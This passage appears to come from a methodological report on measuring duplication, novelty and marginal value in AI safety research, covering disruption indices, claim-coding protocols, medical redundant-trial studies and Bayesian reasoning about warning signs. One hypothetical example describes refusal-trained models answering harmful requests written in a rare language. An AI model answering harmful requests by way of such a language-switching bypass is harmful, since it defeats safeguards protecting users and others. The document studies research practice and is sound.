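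Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because the original study used Web of Science, a commercial database that is not openly available. Holst's team relied partly on a free alternative and tried to reconstruct the original data, which Funk told The Economist they had done improperly. Curry and Waltman (2026) treated the episode as an argument for more open methods in research about science in *Disruption eruption*. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was still not fully resolved, though he saw signs of a possible compromise. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the index outright.

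It would therefore be unwise to cite a general decline in disruption as evidence that safety research is running out of ideas. Chu and Evans's findings on disruption need similar caution. In their fitted results, 49 percent of papers had a disruption score above zero in fields with 1,000 papers a year, but only 13 percent did in fields with 100,000. Large fields are more common in recent decades, when reference lists are longer and databases more complete, and these two changes could account for part of the difference.

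Missing references are an especially serious problem for safety research. Some of its early work appeared on forums and company websites, and databases that include this work may not list its references. If more safety research now appears at conferences, which databases cover better, the field's average disruption score would fall because the records had improved. An analyst would have to check the references of every paper with a score of 1 by hand, and compare safety papers with other machine-learning papers from the same years with equally long reference lists.

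There is too little history to measure a trend in disruption. Only 114 of the tracker's safety papers predate 2023, and not all of those have had five full years to collect citations. A 12-month window would include far more papers, but the citations would mostly come from authors who were already writing when the cited paper appeared. Concentration is the more practical measure for now, because an analyst can compare the first-year citations of equal-sized samples from 2023, 2024 and 2025.

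## Estimating the share of papers that mostly restate known findings

To estimate the share of safety papers that mostly restate known findings, people have to read a sample of papers, write down what each one claims and search for earlier evidence. Counts of new phrases, matched passages and citations don't show whether a paper reports anything that earlier work hadn't established. Nobody appears to have done such a review of safety papers, so the share is unknown.

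### Coding a paper's claims

The study would start with a random sample from a cleaned corpus. An assistant who takes no part in the coding would remove the authors' names, affiliations, acknowledgements and venue from each paper, and note when the work first became public. Two coders would then follow the same coding steps separately.

1. Write down the paper's two or three main claims in a sentence each. Leave out the names of models, and list separately the models, data and methods behind each claim.
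2. Search for the earliest support for each claim, including forum posts, company websites and other fields. Spend a fixed time on each, such as an hour.
3. Note what kind of support it is. An earlier conjecture doesn't establish an empirical claim.
4. Label each claim, then give the paper the label of the claim that adds most.

Software that finds similar passages can suggest earlier sources, but the coder has to read them. A source should count as earlier support only if it was public at least six months before the paper, or however long a typical project takes. Otherwise, if two teams independently did the same work at about the same time, the later paper would count as a restatement.

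| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| New claim | The search finds no earlier version of the claim |
| New test | Earlier work proposed or supported the claim, and the paper tests it in a different way that could have shown it to be wrong |
| Extension | The paper applies an earlier test to models or settings where the outcome was uncertain |
| Replication | The paper deliberately repeats an earlier test to check the result |
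| Synthesis | The paper combines earlier results to support a conclusion that none of them supports alone |
| Restatement | Earlier work had established the claim, and the paper adds no meaningful new test |

Coders will argue most about the word "meaningful", and medicine offers a workable standard for it. In *Exploring redundant research into the effect of tranexamic acid on surgical bleeding*, Ker and Roberts looked at 126 trials of one drug and asked whether concerns about bias, chance or generalisability could justify the apparent repetition. A coder can likewise ask whether a new test removes a source of bias, makes a chance result less likely, or shows whether the finding holds elsewhere. A survey that only lists earlier results does none of these, so it counts as a restatement, though it may save readers a lot of time.

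The estimated share depends heavily on how many of a paper's claims must be old for the paper to count as a restatement. Suppose every paper makes three claims, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of being old. If all three must be old, the share is 22 percent, but if two are enough, it is 65 percent. The protocol above uses the stricter rule, so the study should also report the share of individual claims that are old.

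### An old finding on a much newer model

Imagine that a 2023 paper showed that a model trained to refuse harmful requests would answer them if the user wrote in a rare language. In 2026 another team runs the same test on a much newer model, gets the same result and presents it as a discovery.

Any claim that names the newer model would count as new, since that model didn't exist in 2023, so coders leave model names out. The 2026 paper's claim then reads "models trained to refuse harmful requests will answer them in rare languages", which the 2023 paper already supported. The 2026 paper isn't a replication either, because it wasn't designed to check the earlier result. It is therefore an extension or a restatement, depending on how uncertain the outcome was.

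A simple rule from probability theory gives a rough answer. If we start with no idea how common the weakness is, and all k models tested so far have it, the chance that the next one has it too is

(k + 1) / (k + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next model fails a test is 67 percent after one model has failed it, 80 percent after three and 90 percent after eight. With only one earlier model, the 2026 result was far from certain, so the paper is an extension. If eight models had already failed the same test, the paper would be close to a restatement. However, the rule treats models as interchangeable. If the developer had since trained its models to refuse in many more languages, the old results would be a poor guide, and even a ninth test could be worth running.

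Coders who have seen a result may think it was obvious all along. To guard against this, the study could show a few researchers only the methods and ask them to predict the outcome. If nearly all of them predict it correctly and confidently, the paper is probably a restatement.

Some cases will stay doubtful, so the study should report one figure that counts them as restatements and another that doesn't. The two figures may differ widely. Kim and Hasford (2020), in *Redundant trials can be prevented*, describe a review in which 5.6 percent of Alzheimer's drug trials were redundant under lenient criteria and 42.6 percent under strict ones.

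### How many papers to code

If a share p of n randomly chosen papers are restatements, the 95 percent interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 30 percent of a sample of 200 papers mostly restate known findings, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the interval runs from 24 to 36 percent. That is precise enough to show whether restatements are rare or common.

Detecting a trend takes many more papers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5 percent significance level, each period needs

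n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

papers, where p̄ is the average of the two shares. A rise from 20 to 30 percent requires about 293 papers per period, and a rise from 20 to 25 percent about 1,094. The 2026 conference tracker lists only 215 safety papers from before 2024. An analyst who coded all of them would need about 490 later papers to detect the larger rise, and the tracker has too few papers in any year to detect the smaller one.

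If two coders each read 293 papers from each of two periods, at three hours per paper, the coding would take about 3,500 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person.

Disagreement between coders can matter more than sampling error. Suppose two coders each label 60 of 200 papers as restatements, but only 45 papers get that label from both. They agree on 170 papers overall, or 85 percent, and Cohen's kappa is 0.64. Depending on how a third coder settles the other 30, the share of restatements could be from 22.5 to 37.5 percent, a wider range than the sampling interval. The study should therefore report how often the coders agreed before any discussion, both across all six labels and for restatements against everything else.

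### Redundant trials in medicine

Medicine has the most developed methods for deciding when researchers could have stopped. A meta-analysis pools separate trials into one estimate. If trial i gives an estimate yᵢ with standard error sᵢ, the simplest version is

pooled estimate = Σ(yᵢ/sᵢ²) / Σ(1/sᵢ²)

so that precise trials count for more. A cumulative meta-analysis repeats the calculation each time a new trial appears, which shows when the answer stopped changing.

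*Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) applied this method to 33 trials of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, in heart attack patients. The trials were run between 1959 and 1988. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled result already showed a statistically significant benefit, with the odds of death 26 percent lower. The next 25 trials enrolled 34,542 patients and made the estimate more precise but hardly changed it.

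This became a textbook example of waste, but Boesen and Gluud dispute that in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* (2024). A pooled result that is tested again after every trial has many chances to look significant by luck. When they corrected for this and for differences between the trials, the evidence became conclusive only in 1985, after the two largest trials had begun. They also thought the early trials were too different to pool. Some compared streptokinase with a placebo and others with heparin, another drug, and the larger trials counted deaths over periods from three weeks to six months. They concluded that the two large trials were justified. They did not register a protocol for their analysis in advance, and both work at the unit that developed the correction.

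A question can also look settled when the answer is wrong. Fifteen pooled trials of magnesium for heart attacks seemed to show conclusively that it worked, until a very large trial contradicted them. Egger and Davey Smith (1995) drew lessons from this supposedly "effective, safe, simple" treatment in *Misleading meta-analysis*. Clarke, Brice and Chalmers (2014) collected more than 1,500 cumulative meta-analyses in *Accumulating Research*. Many answers were stable long before the last trial, but some early benefits shrank or disappeared. In one case, researchers ran 16 trials of steroids for head injuries over 23 years, all too small to show whether the treatment helped. A very large trial then showed that it increased deaths. None of the 16 trials settled the question, so a coder would be wrong to call the later ones restatements, even though another small trial would have added little.

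Another approach is to let experts decide when a question is closed. In *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials*, Jia, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied 983 trials in mainland China that compared a standard treatment for a severe type of heart attack with a placebo or no treatment. They called a trial redundant if it was still recruiting patients a year after clinical guidelines had firmly recommended the treatment. Of the 983 trials, 775 (79 percent) were redundant, and all 775 found that the treatment worked. The researchers estimated that these trials led to 1,091 avoidable deaths among patients who didn't get the treatment. The 79 percent applies only to trials of this kind, which become redundant almost by definition once guidelines settle the matter, so it is weak evidence about cardiology as a whole.

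The one-year grace period is a useful precedent for the six-month rule above, although safety research has no equivalent of clinical guidelines. Jia and colleagues also had two people screen each trial independently and a third settle disagreements.

Medical researchers have also measured how often trials acknowledge their predecessors. Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, took 1,523 trials that later meta-analyses had grouped by question. For each trial, they calculated

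earlier trials cited / earlier trials available to cite

counting only trials published more than a year before. The median was 21 percent. Trials typically cited two predecessors, however many there were. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23 percent cited none. According to Kim and Hasford, some even claimed to be the first trial when many had preceded them.

Robinson and Goodman couldn't tell why authors didn't cite earlier trials, and some authors may have used the uncited trials in planning their own. Citation practice has also improved since. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, looked at 4,003 trials that each had at least one relevant review of earlier evidence to cite. The share citing such a review rose from 35.5 percent in 2007–08 to 71.8 percent from 2020 onward.

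A study of safety papers could calculate the same ratio with little extra work, because the coders will already have found earlier work on each claim. A low ratio would suggest that authors often repeat work without knowing it, rather than deliberately retesting results they cite. It wouldn't mean that the papers are redundant.

### Why safety results are hard to pool

Cumulative meta-analysis requires trials with similar patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes. Safety papers seldom meet the equivalent conditions, because they test different models, use different attacks, compare a defence with different alternatives, and judge an attack's success by different rules. Many also report too little about variation between runs for anyone to calculate a standard error.

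Suppose two papers test the same defence against attacks on two models.

| | Success without defence | Success with defence | Fall in points | Relative fall | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 60% | 20% | 40 | 67% | 0.17 |
| Paper B | 15% | 5% | 10 | 67% | 0.30 |

Both papers report the same relative fall, but the fall in percentage points is four times as large in one as in the other. Paper B seems to confirm paper A if the reader compares relative falls, but seems to show that the defence works less well on another model if the reader compares percentage points. If the papers also used different criteria for success, none of the columns would support a fair comparison.

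Other safety claims have no effect size to average. An interpretability paper may claim that a certain feature inside a model represents deception, and a theoretical paper may argue that certain training incentives make deception likely. Coders have to judge whether earlier work had already established such claims.

A paper that finds no failures can look like a restatement of an earlier one and still add evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that alignment research has to provide evidence that dangerous behaviour is absent, including behaviour that an adversary might provoke. One test can disprove a claim of absence, but no finite number can prove it. If n independent tests find no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate in such tests is below about 3/n. That limit is 1 percent after 300 tests, and a second paper that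 runs another 300 without a failure lowers it to 0.5 percent. The second paper adds almost nothing if it only reruns the same prompts on the same model.

It should be possible to pool results when several papers test the same models on the same public benchmark and score the responses in the same way. Coders should then use a cumulative meta-analysis to judge when the answer to the research question became clear, because it is more reliable than their impressions.

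### Mistaking a new idea for an old one

A coder who has read widely will find more genuine predecessors, but may also see predecessors that aren't there. *Conceptual Rounding Errors*, a LessWrong post, describes how readers simplify a new idea that partly overlaps with a familiar one until only the familiar idea is left. Its main example is theories about what might go wrong inside an AI system. "Mesa-optimizers" are systems that pursue their own goals and arise during training because creating one is often the easiest way to solve a task. "Subagents" are parts of one agent whose goals may conflict. For example, an AI could learn internal conflicts from the people it imitates. A reader who treats subagents as mesa-optimizers will have trouble reasoning about them, and a coder who does the same could wrongly label a new paper on subagents as a restatement.

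The post offers examples and no counts, and several readers were unconvinced. One replied that treating similar ideas as the same is often a service, because only their authors think the differences matter. Another pointed out that people give old ideas new names for many reasons, including independent invention and the hope of more citations. A third offered scurvy as a case where a small difference had mattered. The British navy replaced lemons with limes in the belief that acidity cured the disease, but limes contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy returned. (The same commenter warned that the full story is more complicated.)

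Both errors are plausible. To catch them, the post recommends remembering cases where two similar ideas lead to different predictions. Before calling a claim old, a coder should copy out the earlier passage and try to name an observation that would support one version and count against the other. If there is one, the claims differ, and the coder should recheck whether earlier evidence covers the newer one. One commenter objected that people who confuse two ideas don't notice they're doing it, so advice to stop and think won't help. Requiring the check for every restatement label avoids this problem. If a claim is too vague to predict anything, the coder should mark it as unclear.

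Even modest coding errors distort the estimated share. Suppose coders recognise 80 percent of true restatements and mislabel 10 percent of other papers as restatements. If the true share rises from 20 to 30 percent, the measured share rises only from 24 to 31 percent, and detecting that change takes about 640 papers per period instead of the 293 needed with error-free coding. If there were no restatements, the coders would still report 10 percent.

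An analyst can estimate these error rates by mixing in papers whose labels a separate panel has already agreed. They should include old ideas under new names and different ideas described in similar words. If coders recognise a share d of true restatements and wrongly label a share f of the rest, the corrected figure is

true share = (measured share − f) / (d − f)

If the method flags 80 percent of the papers that mostly restate known findings and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, a measured share of 31 percent becomes 30 percent after correction. The correction relies on rates measured on test papers, which will probably be clearer cases than most of the real sample, so it may be inaccurate.

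### A pilot study of alignment papers

The closest thing to such an exercise in safety research is a pilot in which Navaie coded how ten alignment papers support their claims, checking each for five practices. Navaie didn't assess whether the claims were new. Four of the papers were on training models with human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness.

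| Practice | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Discloses enough for scrutiny | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Reports its results completely | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

None of the ten papers cited a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. Ten papers are weak support for this, since the interval still includes rates above a quarter. Navaie was also the only coder, so there is no measure of agreement between coders, and calls the figures indicative only. A separate audit of eight alignment papers reached a kappa of 0.79, but it scored research practices such as sharing code and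 data, which are probably easier to agree on than whether an idea is old.

A more basic problem is that the measure missed replications that appeared after a paper was published. A paper can rarely cite an independent check of its own new claim, because other teams usually can't test the claim until the paper is public. Finding out how often safety claims get checked would require tracking each claim after publication.

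Navaie plans a full study of at least 30 papers with two coders. If none of 30 papers cited independent verification, the upper limit on the share that do would fall from 28 to 11 percent. Labeling claims as new or old in that study would test the protocol with little extra work, although a sample of 30 papers could estimate a 30 percent share of restatements only to within about 16 percentage points.

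If independent checks turn out to be rare, many claims that safety researchers treat as known will rest on one team's experiment. A second paper that reaches the same conclusion with its own data may be the first independent check, which can matter to anyone whose decisions depend on the claim. Coders should label it a new test, even if its authors believed the finding was new.

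## Testing whether these measures indicate low marginal value

Suppose a study of one safety topic found that many papers repeat earlier answers, that hardly anyone reads the newer papers, and that experts find them less and less novel. Together, these findings would make a strong case for sending the next researcher elsewhere, because each makes a harmless explanation for the others less likely. If the repeated answers were useful checks, people who relied on them would cite them. If good papers were going unread because the field is overloaded, experts who were asked to read them would find something new. If novelty were falling because researchers were consolidating earlier results, their papers should attract readers.

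The conclusion is also plausible because researchers usually try the most promising ideas first, leaving less promising ones for those who arrive later. Other safety topics have received little attention. The 2026 conference tracker lists 657 papers on interpretability but only 34 on scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. If the two topics were equally important and equally difficult, the 35th paper on scheming would probably add more than the 658th on interpretability. But topics are rarely equal in importance or difficulty, and none of the measures accounts for either.

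### Promising problems attract more people

The main confound is that people crowd into a topic partly because it is promising. Suppose solving one problem is worth 100 units to the people who need the solution, and solving another is worth 20. Five teams work on the first and one on the second, and each team has an independent 30 percent chance of success. In the model of independent teams described earlier, a sixth team on the first problem would add about 5 units, and a second team on the other would add 4.2. The crowded problem is still the better choice for a new team, although it would produce far more twin papers and lost races.

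Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this pattern in structural biology. They used what scientists knew about each protein before anyone solved its structure, such as its type, organism and number of earlier papers, to predict how highly cited a paper on the structure would be. They called this prediction the project's potential, and compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

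High-potential structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be part of a race, an increase of over 60 percent on a base of about 6 percent. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner. They were also 0.7 standard deviations worse on an index of precision and fit to the experimental data.

Competition probably caused much of the quality gap, though some of it may arise because the most cited proteins are harder to solve. When Hill and Stein controlled for the size and complexity of each structure, the gap shrank by only about 10 percent. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that tried to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups had less reason to race, and the quality of their work fell less steeply as potential rose.

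Other evidence links importance to independent discovery. Clancy reports that in Hagstrom's 1966 survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to say somebody had anticipated their work, even after Hagstrom controlled for their number of papers. More valuable US patents are also more likely to lead examiners to reject a later application as not new, although Clancy warns against relying heavily on that result.

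Most of these studies treat work as important if it is highly cited, which is a weakness. Hill and Stein's prediction used the number of earlier papers on a protein, so their measure of potential partly reflects how popular the protein already was. They also point out that high-potential projects will attract more competition only if researchers agree on which projects those are. They tested this in a survey experiment with 8,237 replies from structural biologists and scientists in other fields, not including computer science. Respondents in every field expected more competition for projects with higher potential, but the effect was much larger in structural biology.

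Safety researchers disagree about which topics matter, and some may choose a topic because its experiments are cheap or its papers are easy to publish. The number of papers on a safety topic may therefore be a weaker indicator of its importance than the number of teams pursuing a protein is of the protein's importance.

Even an important topic can attract too many people. Hill and Stein mention this risk of over-entry, which arises because each researcher ignores the cost to rivals. Suppose the teams that solve the 100-unit problem share the credit equally, and each team could instead earn 12 units of credit by contributing 12 units of value on a problem of its own. With n teams, each can expect credit of

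100 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) / n

A seventh team would expect 13.1 units and join, while an eighth would expect 11.8 and stay away. Yet the seventh team adds only 3.5 units of value. The remaining 9.6 units of its expected credit would otherwise have gone to the first six teams. Three teams would have been best, since the third adds 14.7 units and the fourth only 10.3.

If researchers choose topics for the credit they bring, a topic can be more important than its neighbours and still have too many people working on it. This argument gives critics of crowded topics a better case than a count of papers does.

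### When duplicated work is useful

If researchers rush the most important problems the most, repeating their work may be quite valuable, because some repeated work on a popular topic fixes flaws in the hurried original. Scientists later re-solved many protein structures that had first been solved in a hurry. The best later versions closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality between the originals and the structures that structural-genomics groups would probably have produced.

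This repair work was expensive because a second team usually has to grow new crystals and start almost from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that it has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The first improvement took 3.1 years to appear on average. Only 20,420 of 54,172 repeated structures outside races (38 percent) were of higher quality, though some of the others may have had a different purpose. In safety research, the effort needed to repeat work varies much more. Rerunning another team's released code may take a day, while most teams may be unable to retrain a large model.

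Duplication can also protect a field against one team's failure, but in the model of independent teams, each extra team adds less protection than the one before.

If one researcher misses an important idea, someone else is probably more likely to find it than they would be to find a typical idea. Clancy calculates that if an important idea has a 10 percent chance each year of occurring to someone else who then publishes it, there is a 12 percent chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years, compared with over half for a typical idea. The 10 percent is an assumption, but the conclusion is reasonable. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance nobody foresees, because few people work on them, so insurance against missing ideas is worth least on crowded topics.

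Evidence from the First World War suggests that if one researcher misses an idea, often nobody else will find it. The war cut off scientists on each side from the other side's journals and conferences. In a study that Clancy describes, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent, and that the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year of the war. If most discoveries had been inevitable, the two sides should have kept publishing similar work. But titles are a rough guide to content, and governments may have steered scientists towards their own military needs.

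A third benefit is training. New researchers often learn by repeating a known result. Their papers may add little to the literature, but the skill they gain may be more valuable. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, is behind 48 safety papers in the tracker, more than any other organisation.

Accidental duplication is usually a poor way to get any of these benefits. A good check concentrates on the weakest part of a result that other people depend on, whereas an accidental duplicate repeats whatever two teams happened to think of at the same time, often with the same oversights. Racing can also make both results less reliable. In Hill and Stein's survey experiment, structural biologists who imagined strong competition expected to finish sooner and do fewer quality checks. Their ratings of how likely they were to repeat the main experiment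 or run additional ones fell by 5 to 10 percent.

A planned backup would use a different approach, because rival projects that share an approach may fail together. A supervisor who wants a student to learn by repeating earlier work can choose a finding that nobody has checked. The benefits of duplication therefore strongly support funding replications, but they do little to justify a crowded topic.

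Hill and Stein's model defines more exactly when a rival stops being useful. In structural biology, growing crystals is the uncertain step, so several teams are better than one until somebody succeeds. After that, a second team adds nothing, because turning good crystals into a structure mostly takes steady work. Structural biologists once had an informal rule of leaving a protein to whoever had crystallised it, but the rule became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

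The rule would work less well for AI safety research, where the uncertainty often lasts until the end of a project. A method that finds deception in a small model may fail on a large one, so a second team with a different method may still be useful after the first reports promising results.

### Measuring output per researcher

Duplication and novelty are indirect signs of falling returns. A more direct approach divides what a field achieves by the effort it puts in:

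research productivity = output of ideas / number of researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) applied this to several industries with well-recorded results. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is a fall in research productivity of about 6.8 percent a year.

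Even with good records, measured research productivity depends on which research is included. Between 1969 and 2009, research on improving US corn seed grew 23-fold, and its productivity fell 52-fold. When Bloom and colleagues also included research on protecting crops from pests and weeds, productivity fell only 12-fold. For cotton, productivity rose instead of falling when they used the wider definition.

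The medical example is the most relevant to a study of safety papers. Bloom and colleagues measured output in years of life saved and used publications to measure research effort, an input. Between 1975 and 2006, cancer publications increased 3.5-fold and productivity fell by a factor of 1.2. When they counted only publications on clinical trials, effort increased 14-fold and productivity fell by a factor of 4.8. On this approach, a rise in safety papers from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025 would show only that researchers are putting more effort into the field.

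The ratio is still an average, so an analyst who wants the marginal value has to compare changes in output with changes in effort.

The choice of output measure can also reverse the answer. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a proportional improvement, so a constant flow of ideas means constant exponential growth. Counting the transistors added each year instead would show that output per researcher had risen enormously. They acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

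*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) used patents to measure ideas and tracked patenting by all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input increased, while firms' average growth declined after controlling for growth in their patents. Patents have the same problem as papers, though, since a firm can file more of them without having better ideas.

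Safety research has no agreed measure of output comparable to crop yields or years of life saved. The harms that worry many safety researchers most have not happened, so there is no equivalent of a death rate to track. The danger also changes as models become more capable. Suppose newer models would double expected harm from 10 units to 20, but a safeguard halves it. Expected harm stays at 10, so a before-and-after comparison shows no output, even though the safeguard prevented 10 units of expected harm. An analyst would have to estimate what would have happened without the research, which is the quantity in dispute.

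One narrower measure of output is how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds against the best available defence. This could work for a topic like safeguards, but it would miss any benefit from interpretability research that had not yet led to a defence. Counting established findings would also be hard, because none of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot cited independent verification of its main claim.

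Software also cannot yet weight papers by how much they matter. The 2026 tracker's developers wanted to score each paper's relevance to extreme risks, but they found that language models did this poorly and noted that even people's judgements sometimes conflict. They gave no figures, and a stronger model or better instructions might improve the results. For now, an automatic relevance score would need the same testing as a novelty score.

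### Three ways to test the inference

Researchers could find out whether the measures predict marginal value by comparing them with something closer to it.

The quickest test would be to have experts rate papers without seeing author names, venues or crowding scores. For each paper, they would estimate how much the result is worth each year to the people who use it, and how much later somebody else would have produced it. Multiplying the two estimates gives a rough value for what the paper added. For example, a finding worth 10 units a year that a rival would have published three months later adds 2.5 units, while a finding worth 2 units a year that nobody else would have reached for five years adds 10.

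Bornmann and colleagues set a precedent by comparing novelty scores with experts' tags on biomedical papers. But experts had recommended every paper in their sample, so it contained few of the weak papers this test needs. A safety study should draw papers at random and ask experts about novelty separately, since *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* warns that novelty differs from impact. It should also include many papers by newcomers to the field and from projects that barely won funding, because these are closer to what one more researcher would write, whereas the average rating of all papers on a topic reflects the topic's average value.

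The study would need many topics, because crowding is a property of topics, not papers. With the tracker's 17 subdomains, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.63 between a measure and the experts' ratings. With 50 narrower topics, it would have the same chance of detecting one of about 0.39. Reading more papers on each topic would make the ratings steadier but wouldn't add topics. Experts may also overrate their own subject, so each paper should have at least one rater from a neighbouring field.

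A slower test would check, two years after a paper's publication, whether later researchers had used its method or data, or whether a company had adopted its findings in a safeguard. Citation alone wouldn't count. Use is better evidence than experts' opinions, but it can still overstate marginal value. If twin papers describe the same defence, and a company adopts it and cites both, each appears useful even though either alone would have been enough. An analyst should credit the pair once and ask how much longer the company would have waited if only the second paper had existed.

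Use is also hard to observe. Companies don't describe all their safeguards in public, and a team may abandon a bad idea because of a paper without recording why. Crowded topics also have more researchers who could use a result, so the study should report use outside the topic separately.

The strongest evidence would come from natural experiments, events that move researchers between topics for reasons unrelated to the topics' prospects. A funder might close a programme because its own income fell, or a fellowship might assign equally qualified applicants to mentors by lottery. Suppose a topic with 50 researchers and 40 useful results a year loses ten people, and its output falls to 38. Output on a similar topic that lost nobody grows by 5 percent over the same period, so the first topic would probably have reached 42. By this estimate, the departures reduced output by four results, or 0.4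 per person, half the topic's average of 0.8. If the ten people add seven equally useful results a year elsewhere, the net gain is three.

The collapse of the Soviet Union was such an event for mathematics. After decades of partial isolation, many Soviet mathematicians emigrated. Clancy reports that Borjas and Doran found large effects on American mathematicians' jobs but little change in the total number of papers or in citations to them. This fits the view that extra mathematicians added little, but it also fits a simpler explanation, in which universities had a fixed number of posts and newcomers displaced people who would have been just as productive.

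Few departures from AI safety topics make a good test, because funders and laboratories often leave a topic when they think it has stopped producing useful results. Output may then fall because the topic has poor prospects, even if the people who left would have added little. A large fellowship programme could avoid this problem by taking applicants who are equally willing to work on two topics and randomly assigning them to one.

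### What happens when a score becomes a target

A measure that passes these tests may stop working once researchers know that funders or conferences use it. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* proposes that search engines should let readers sort papers by novelty, which would give authors a reason to raise their scores. Doron-Arad and Mossel caution against making textual distinctiveness a target, because doing so would reward unusual wording over insight and be easy to game.

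The other measures can also be manipulated in ways that would leave readers worse off. An author can raise a new-phrase score by renaming an old method and persuading a few colleagues to adopt the name, or raise a disruption score by leaving a rival's paper out of the reference list. A topic could appear less crowded if its researchers stopped disclosing concurrent work.

The damage should be smaller if funders use the measures only to compare whole topics, not to rank individual papers or people, since one author gains little by changing a topic's average. Analysts should also have people read and rate a new random sample of papers each year. If the scores improve while the readers' ratings stay the same, authors may have learned to write for the score.

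### How far one warning sign should change an opinion

Bayes' rule shows how much a noisy measure should change someone's mind. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a topic has low marginal value. A warning sign, such as a high rate of twin papers, appears in 60 percent of topics with low marginal value and in 40 percent of the others. If the funder sees the sign, the probability becomes

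(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.48 = 50%

Of 100 such topics, 48 would show the sign, and 24 of those would have low marginal value. Many of the other 24 could be important topics that attract people for good reasons. If the sign is absent, the probability of low marginal value falls to 31 percent.

The funder could collect more signs. If the signs are independent, their combined effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The funder starts at odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3, and each sign multiplies them by 60/40, or 1.5. Three signs would raise the probability from 40 to 69 percent.

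The signs are unlikely to be independent. Rapid growth alone can produce more twin papers, closer text matches in the archive and a lower average novelty score, because many of the authors are new. Suppose that once the first sign has appeared, each further sign appears in 90 percent of low-value topics and 85 percent of the others. Each further sign then multiplies the odds that a topic is low-value by only about 1.06.

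| Signs seen | Probability if independent | Probability if strongly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 51% |
| 3 | 69% | 53% |

A funder who treated the correlated signs as independent would count almost the same evidence three times. To avoid this, an analyst can record which signs appear together across many topics and estimate how much information each adds to the others. If there are too few topics for that, it is safer to choose one measure in advance and use the rest to check it. Measures from different sources, such as a survey of abandoned projects and a blind reading of papers, should overlap less than two scores calculated from the same abstracts.

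Reducing false alarms helps more than catching additional cases. If the sign appeared in 80 percent of low-value topics instead of 60, and the false alarm rate stayed at 40 percent, seeing the sign would raise the probability that a topic is low-value to 57 percent. If it still appeared in 60 percent of them but the false alarm rate fell to 20 percent, the probability would rise to 67 percent. The validation studies could provide real values for both rates. Until then, an analyst can at least check for the most likely cause of a false alarm before relying on any measure.

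| Measure | Likeliest false alarm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Twin papers | The field has grown, so more pairs match by chance | Compare the count with the number predicted from an earlier year |
| Scooping rate | An important problem has attracted several teams | Compare topics that experts consider equally important |
| Novelty score | Newcomers or less selective venues have changed the mix of papers | Follow the same authors and venues over time |
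| Text similarity | Authors use the same AI writing tools | Have a model polish older papers, then count matches again |
| Citation concentration | Many papers use one benchmark or tool | Remove citations that only record such use |
| Disruption index | Reference lists have become longer or databases more complete | Compare papers with equally long and complete reference lists |
| Share of restatements | Coders mistake a new idea for a familiar one | Ask what observation would tell the two ideas apart |
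| Output per researcher | The chosen output misses part of the benefit | Repeat the calculation with a different output |
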